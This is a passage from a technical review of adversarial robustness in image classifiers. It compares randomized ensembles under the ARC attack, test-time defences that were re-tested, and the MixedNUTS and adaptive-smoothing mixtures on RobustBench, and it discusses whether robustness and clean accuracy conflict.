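| None | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.34 | 100% |
| Both lowered equally | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Only the first lowered | −0.1, 0.9 | 0.54 | 50% |

The second row has the highest loss, so an attack that maximizes average loss selects it, even though it fools neither model. Fooling just one would halve the accuracy. Repeating PGD from more starting points doesn't help if the attack still keeps the result with the highest average loss. With ten random restarts on a pair of ResNet-20 networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag measured 62.95% accuracy, slightly higher than the 61.10% from a single run.

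Their own attack, ARC, deals with the models one at a time:

1. Start with the model that the system chooses most often, and move the image in the direction that fools it soonest.
2. For the next model, add enough of that model's own best direction to fool it if its boundary lies within reach, then scale the whole change to the permitted size.
3. Keep the new change only if the average accuracy doesn't rise.

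For a neural network, ARC treats each model as linear around the current image and repeats these steps many times with small changes. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that for linear two-class models, if every model classifies the clean image correctly and a damaging change exists, ARC finds one. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared the two attacks at ε = 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

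| Dataset and network | One robust model, PGD | Random pair, PGD on average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The random pair was less robust than its first model alone in every case. The best probability of choosing the first model was about 0.9 under the old attack but 1 under ARC, so adding the second model only reduced robustness. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later derived conditions under which a random choice can help and proposed a way to train such ensembles.

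This failure doesn't carry over directly to mixtures of g and h. An average gives one fixed answer, so the loss of the averaged probabilities is closer to the attacker's aim than the average of two separate losses. Averaging also makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by fooling only g. If a system picks g at random one time in ten, such an attacker makes it wrong one time in ten, however confident h is. If the system instead averages the two with a weight of 0.1 on g, h still determines the answer whenever its margin exceeds 0.11.

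For the CIFAR-100 pair in MixedNUTS, choosing g at random one time in ten would raise clean accuracy by only 1.6 points and could lower robust accuracy by up to 4.3 points. Like the random pair, however, MixedNUTS makes an attack's success depend on an abrupt choice between two models. The input change that most increases a smooth loss may not be the one that flips that choice.

### Other additions to robust models

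Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an iterative computation for each new image, usually to clean it or to adjust the network. Five of the nine, like mixing, build on a network that was already robust. Robust accuracies in the table are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Robust network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Wu and colleagues (2021) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
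| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Mao and colleagues (2021) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |

Four of the five defences made the network less robust. The fifth, anti-adversary, changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it would already give. This leaves the decision boundary unchanged but flattens the loss so much that gradient and score-based attacks work poorly. Under RayS, an attack that ignores confidence, accuracy was the same with and without the defence. Adversarial images made for the robust network alone lowered accuracy further, to 63.7% in both cases.

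All five defences were said to make a robust network *more* robust. Bai and colleagues claim only that their mixtures keep most of h's robustness. This is easier to believe, especially because the margin lemma explains how it could happen. The record is more worrying for TTC and DOC, two recent gated defences for CLIP that also alter images at test time and whose papers report large gains in robustness.

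### Tests by outsiders

The attacks on adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS described so far all come from the researchers who built them. Bai and colleagues have released code and models for both methods, so others can try stronger attacks.

RobustBench offers a partly independent check. Its rules exclude models that use randomness or optimisation during inference, or that have zero gradients, because AutoAttack can't test them reliably. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*RobustBench*, 2020) also invite outside adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its result may be too high. For their RobustBench submission, Bai and colleagues gave MixedNUTS the direct bypass, which lets the standard AutoAttack program run on it unchanged. The benchmark's figure therefore depends on a gradient that Bai and colleagues designed.

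According to Bai and colleagues, a version of SODEF built on a stronger network scored 71.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which flagged the result as potentially unreliable. An adaptive attack lowered the score to 64.20%, so the warning was justified. AutoAttack raised no such warning for the strongest adaptive smoothing models. That counts in their favour, but the 12 images in the weaker MixedNUTS test show that a result can be off by more than a percentage point without triggering the warning.

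AutoAttack seems to miss little on ordinary robust networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined up to 17 attacks against the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences and lowered their robust accuracy by at most 0.99 points more than AutoAttack did. An error of that size in h's measured robust accuracy would affect h and the mixture alike, so it would hardly change the comparison. The larger risk is a weakness in the mixing rule, which would affect only the mixture.

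The adaptive smoothing mixture beats h in *OODRobustBench*, the outside test that Bai and colleagues cite. This makes it less likely that the mixing network only recognises familiar attacks. But unfamiliar attacks aren't necessarily designed to target the mixing rule. And if an attack is mild, robust accuracy stays close to clean accuracy, so the mixture would lead simply because it makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images.

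### Which gains rest on proofs and which on attacks

The methods have faced tests of very different strength.

| Result | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|
| Certified accuracy of ACE, ACES and fixed-weight mixtures with a certified h | Proof, within the certified radius |
| MixedNUTS on three datasets | AutoAttack through a smooth stand-in |
| Strongest adaptive smoothing mixtures | AutoAttack through the mixing network |
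| Better trade-off than TRADES on CIFAR-10 | Adapted AutoAttack on 1,000 images |
| Similar trade-off to IAAT and PLS | 20-step PGD |
| Advantage of a learned weight over a fixed one on CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD |
| Soups between a standard and a robust model | 40-step PGD or AutoPGD |
| Jointly trained mixtures of experts | AutoAttack on the standard half |
| Gated corrections for CLIP | Attacks that ignore the defence |

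Results that rest on PGD need the most caution, because PGD overestimates the robustness of mixtures more than that of single networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the TRADES network, accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under white-box PGD by 4.1 points for h and by 13.5 points for the mixture with the AutoAttack-trained mixing network. On CIFAR-100, the differences were 3.9 points for h and 6.0 for the mixture.

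If fixed-weight mixtures behave similarly, the tie with IAAT under PGD could become a clear loss under AutoAttack. The advantage over TRADES is better supported, because Bai and colleagues found that ordinary fixed-weight mixing retained that advantage under their adapted AutoAttack.

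## Do the gains show that robustness and accuracy do not conflict?

Assuming the mixtures' measured accuracies are correct, whether they show that robustness and accuracy are compatible depends on the images that h gets wrong and the mixture gets right.

### Recovered images stay vulnerable

In a mixture with one-hot outputs from g and α = 0.8, g can correct h's mistakes on clean images. For example, if h gives a picture of a cat 0.45 for "dog", 0.40 for "cat" and 0.15 for "horse", while g predicts "cat", the mixture's score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.52 for "cat" and 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 for "dog", so it predicts "cat".

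An attacker now only has to change g's prediction. If h's probabilities stay the same and g predicts any other class, "cat" scores 0.32 and "dog" at least 0.36. The same happens with every image that h gets wrong. If g doesn't predict the correct class, that class can't get the highest score, because h already ranks another class above it.

An attacker can easily change g's answer. AutoAttack reduced all the standard models in Bai and colleagues' main pairs to 0% accuracy, and much smaller changes are often enough. CLIP's accuracy, for example, fell to 1.74% at ε = 1/255. A change that small would shift h's probability for a class by only about 0.016, at the average rate that Bai and colleagues estimated for a TRADES network. The wrong class in h would therefore stay ahead of the correct one unless it led by less than about 0.03.

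A recovered image therefore raises clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. It doesn't lower robust accuracy either, since a clean mistake already counts as a failure under attack.

There are some exceptions:

- g may withstand the attack on a particular image, though the 0% figures show how rarely that happens at the usual radii. Recovered images can more easily survive much smaller changes.
- The alterations that fool g may happen to push h towards the correct class. To protect the image, this would have to be true of every alteration that fools g.
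- An attacker who has a copy of h but not of g may leave g's answer intact.
- Without one-hot outputs, the mixture can be right when both models are wrong. If g favours "dog", h favours "horse" and both rank "cat" a close second, the average may favour "cat".

The mixture can also withstand an attack that defeats h alone, if g is correct and h has low confidence on every alteration that fools h. Such cases did not offset the losses in *MixedNUTS*, where the mixture's robust accuracy was below h's on all three datasets.

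Subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy gives the share of images that a classifier gets right only when nobody attacks them.

| Dataset | Classifier | Right even under attack | Right only when clean | Wrong when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | h alone | 71.07% | 22.20% | 6.73% |
| | MixedNUTS | 69.71% | 25.48% | 4.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | h alone | 42.67% | 32.55% | 24.78% |
| | MixedNUTS | 41.80% | 41.28% | 16.92% |
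| ImageNet | h alone | 59.56% | 19.36% | 21.08% |
| | MixedNUTS | 58.50% | 22.98% | 18.52% |

On every dataset, the middle group grows and the other two shrink. On CIFAR-100, 57% of h's correct answers stay correct under attack, but only 50% of the mixture's do.

A better rule for choosing the weight wouldn't change this. Even with the ideal α(x) from Bai and colleagues' theorem, the mixture is right only where at least one model is right. If an altered input fools g, and h is also wrong on it, a one-hot mixture of the two is wrong at any weight.

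### Two readings of the same figures

Bai and colleagues are mainly concerned with deployment. They argue that practitioners avoid robust models because these models are less accurate on clean data, and that mixing leaves practitioners with "less to lose" when they adopt one.

 That is a reasonable view of a service where most images are clean. If attackers alter a share q of the images, a classifier's overall accuracy is

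(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

From the published accuracies, one can calculate the range of q in which the mixture beats both of its components.

| Dataset | Mixture beats g if q is above | Mixture beats h if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 7% | 71% |

These ranges are wide, so a user who expects a moderate number of attacks has good reason to prefer the mixture. But the calculation assumes that attacks fall on random images. An attacker who can choose the image will pick a vulnerable one, and the mixture is vulnerable on more images than h is.

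On the other reading, mixing changes which errors a classifier makes but doesn't make it robust wherever it is accurate. The mixture is more likely to be right about an untampered image, but its correct answers are less likely to survive tampering. Resistance to tampering may matter more for a security system that must withstand deliberate attacks.

The two readings are compatible. Mixing improves the pair of clean and robust accuracies (the first reading), but the recovered images almost never count toward both (the second).

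### How much of the gain comes from mixing itself

A mixture differs from its robust component in three ways: it also draws on whatever data g was trained on, it uses more computation, and it combines two kinds of training.

The data matters most on CIFAR-100, where g was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and h's extra images came from a diffusion model. By the earlier accounting, using the standard WideResNet-28-10 from Bunzel's list as g would add about 2.8 points instead of 8.1, so about two-thirds of the gain would come from g's better pre-training and design. This estimate is rough, and a standard network as large as h would probably do better than the WideResNet-28-10.

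Mixing still has the advantage that it can use large pre-training datasets. Bai and colleagues describe MixedNUTS as the first robust ImageNet model to benefit from pre-training on sets as large as ImageNet-21k. But a gain from more data does not show whether robustness and accuracy conflict when the data is the same.

The extra computation varies by dataset. The table gives the number of weights and the arithmetic operations per image.

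| Dataset | h alone | MixedNUTS | Increase in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267 million; 121 billion | 500 million; 151 billion | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 267 million; 78 billion | 500 million; 108 billion | 39% |
| ImageNet | 198 million; 68 billion | 395 million; 137 billion | 101% |

On ImageNet, the mixture needs twice the computation to gain 2.56 points of clean accuracy. A fair control would give a single network the same resources. Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES network that matched the mixture's resources, but it is a weak control because they kept a training schedule that probably didn't suit it and tested it on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

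Other results suggest that size does help when the training suits it. In the RobustBench list maintained by Croce and colleagues, two networks from one 2023 paper differ mainly in size. The smaller, a WideResNet-28-10, has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, while the WideResNet-70-16 has 93.25% and 70.69%. A larger single network can therefore improve both accuracies. Bai and colleagues reply that getting these gains from a larger network takes a long search over designs and settings, which mixing avoids. That is a good practical argument, but it doesn't show how well the best single network of equal size could do.

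The earlier comparison with TRADES is the clearest evidence for mixing itself, because g and h shared their architecture and data. Pre-training can't explain the mixtures' advantage there, though the doubled computation might explain some of it. But IAAT's single network did about as well as the mixtures under PGD, so better training can also recover some of the accuracy that TRADES loses.

Bai and colleagues also plot their strongest CIFAR-10 mixture far above IAAT. We can learn little about mixing from this comparison, because both networks in that mixture were trained with newer methods and more data than the IAAT network.

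### What single robust networks can do now

Single networks have improved since Bai and colleagues chose which classifiers to pair. The leading CIFAR-10 entries and the two mixtures are shown below, from a February 2026 copy of the RobustBench list that was last updated about eleven months earlier.

| Rank | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
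| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023), h in MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |

Among the 50 most robust models, only the mixtures had clean accuracy above 94%. The leading network has 1.5 points less clean accuracy than MixedNUTS but 4 points more robust accuracy, so neither is better on both measures.

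Compared with h, however, the leading network improves both accuracy and robustness. It classifies 19.97% of images correctly when they are clean but wrongly when they are attacked, compared with 22.20% for h and 25.48% for MixedNUTS. Better robust training can therefore protect images that were vulnerable, which mixing almost never does.

The network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the resulting losses with a formula of the form

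L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. With good images, increasing N and D at about the same rate was most efficient. The larger TRADES network increased only N, which is another reason to doubt it as a control.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ training operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. The prediction extends far beyond the experiments, so the exact limit is uncertain.

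In a small study, they also asked people to classify attacked images and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% as well. In about 10% of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Even a classifier as good as a person would then have lower robust accuracy than clean accuracy. That gap would come from how the test defines a correct answer and wouldn't mean that training for one accuracy harms the other.

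### Training one network for both goals

Two methods from 2026 try to improve the balance between robustness and clean accuracy without running a second network at test time. One, from *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), starts from an experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Wang, Ye and colleagues picked out training images near a decision boundary, which the network classified correctly but which an attack of a tenth of the usual radius could cause it to misclassify. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly affected the final robustness, and a suitable weaker attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust.

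This fits the argument about recovered images. If a network is unlikely to become robust on an image, training it to withstand the full attack there may lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. Mixing makes a similar concession at test time by using g's prediction where h has low confidence.

Wang and colleagues therefore use a reduced attack on the boundary images and add a second term to the loss. The trainer makes two variants of an image, x₁ and x₂, by ordinary changes such as cropping, and attacks each to get x₁′ and x₂′. The extra term rewards the network f for satisfying

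f(λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′) ≈ λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)

The prediction for a blend of attacked inputs should match the same blend of the predictions for the clean inputs. The paper reports a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than four standard baselines and 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

The other method is closer to mixing. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, train a small *student* network to imitate two larger *teachers*, one standard and one robust. The main part of the loss is

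(1 − w) · CE(student on x, g on x) + w · CE(student on x′, h on x′)

The student copies g on clean images and h on attacked ones. A further term makes its internal features resemble those of the robust teacher or, in one version, those of both teachers. With w = 0.9, a ResNet-18 student had the following accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher only | 83.25% | 51.81% |
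| Both teachers, robust features | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Both teachers, features from both | 84.02% | 51.89% |

The second teacher adds about 0.8 points of clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged. Part of that gain may come from the training settings. With different regularization, the student with one teacher reached 83.62%, which halves the advantage. Takahashi and colleagues also found that two teachers helped larger students more, presumably because a small network lacks the capacity to learn from both.

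Even within one network, most of the extra correct answers were vulnerable to attack. *Generalist++*, which averages a standard and a robust learner during training, did better in this respect because it raised both clean and robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues object that distilling two models into a new one takes a long time, but the distilled model takes less compute to run than a mixture.

### Is the room for mixing shrinking?

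Mixing can recover at most about the difference in clean accuracy between the standard classifier g and the robust classifier h. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-152 of 98.50% clean accuracy as g, the gap was 13.6 points for the TRADES network of 2019, 5.2 points for the robust model in MixedNUTS, and 4.8 points for the leading network of 2024. Better robust models had therefore closed most of the gap before Bai and colleagues built their strongest mixtures, and they acknowledge that CIFAR-10 leaves little to gain.

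The newest robust network, from 2024, could still be worth mixing. MixedNUTS closed 37% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and kept 98.1% of h's robust accuracy. If it did the same with the 2024 network, the result would have about 95.4% clean and 72.3% robust accuracy, better than the current MixedNUTS on both. This projection could fail if the new network's margins are less favourable.

CIFAR-100 leaves more room for improvement. The clean-accuracy gap to the ResNet-152 fell from 22.2 points with the 2020 robust model to 16.2 with the 2023 one, and MixedNUTS closed about half of the remaining gap. Much of this gap comes from the ResNet-152's pre-training, so it will last until robust networks can use pre-training data equally well.

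On ImageNet, the gap in clean accuracy depends heavily on the robust model's design. Three robust models from 2023 scored below the ConvNeXt V2-L's 86.18%: a RaWideResNet-101-2 by 12.7 points, a modified ConvNeXt-L by 9.2 and the Swin-L in MixedNUTS by 7.3. Mixing doubles the computation, which is a large increase for the moderate amount of accuracy left to recover.

Standard models also keep improving, which widens the gap again, and in MixedNUTS g could even be a large vision-language model.

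### What this means for the theoretical dispute

Bai and colleagues cite both sides of the dispute. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the trade-off is inherent, while Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are far enough apart to avoid it. In the striped line described earlier, the two accuracies conflict because points of different classes lie within the attack radius of each other. That conflict doesn't arise if real images of different classes are well separated.

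Separation would also make the mixtures' gains less surprising. If no point lies within the attack radius of two images from different classes, we can raise any robust classifier's clean accuracy to 100% by correcting its answer at each clean image it gets wrong, and nowhere else. Robust accuracy can't fall, because every image within the attack radius of a corrected point has the same class as that point. However, the classifier may still get the corrected images wrong after the slightest change to them.

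A mixture does something similar with g's predictions in place of the correct labels, so its higher clean accuracy is compatible with both positions. A classifier whose robust accuracy came close to a standard model's clean accuracy would be stronger evidence against an inherent conflict. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is still about 25 points below a standard model's clean accuracy.
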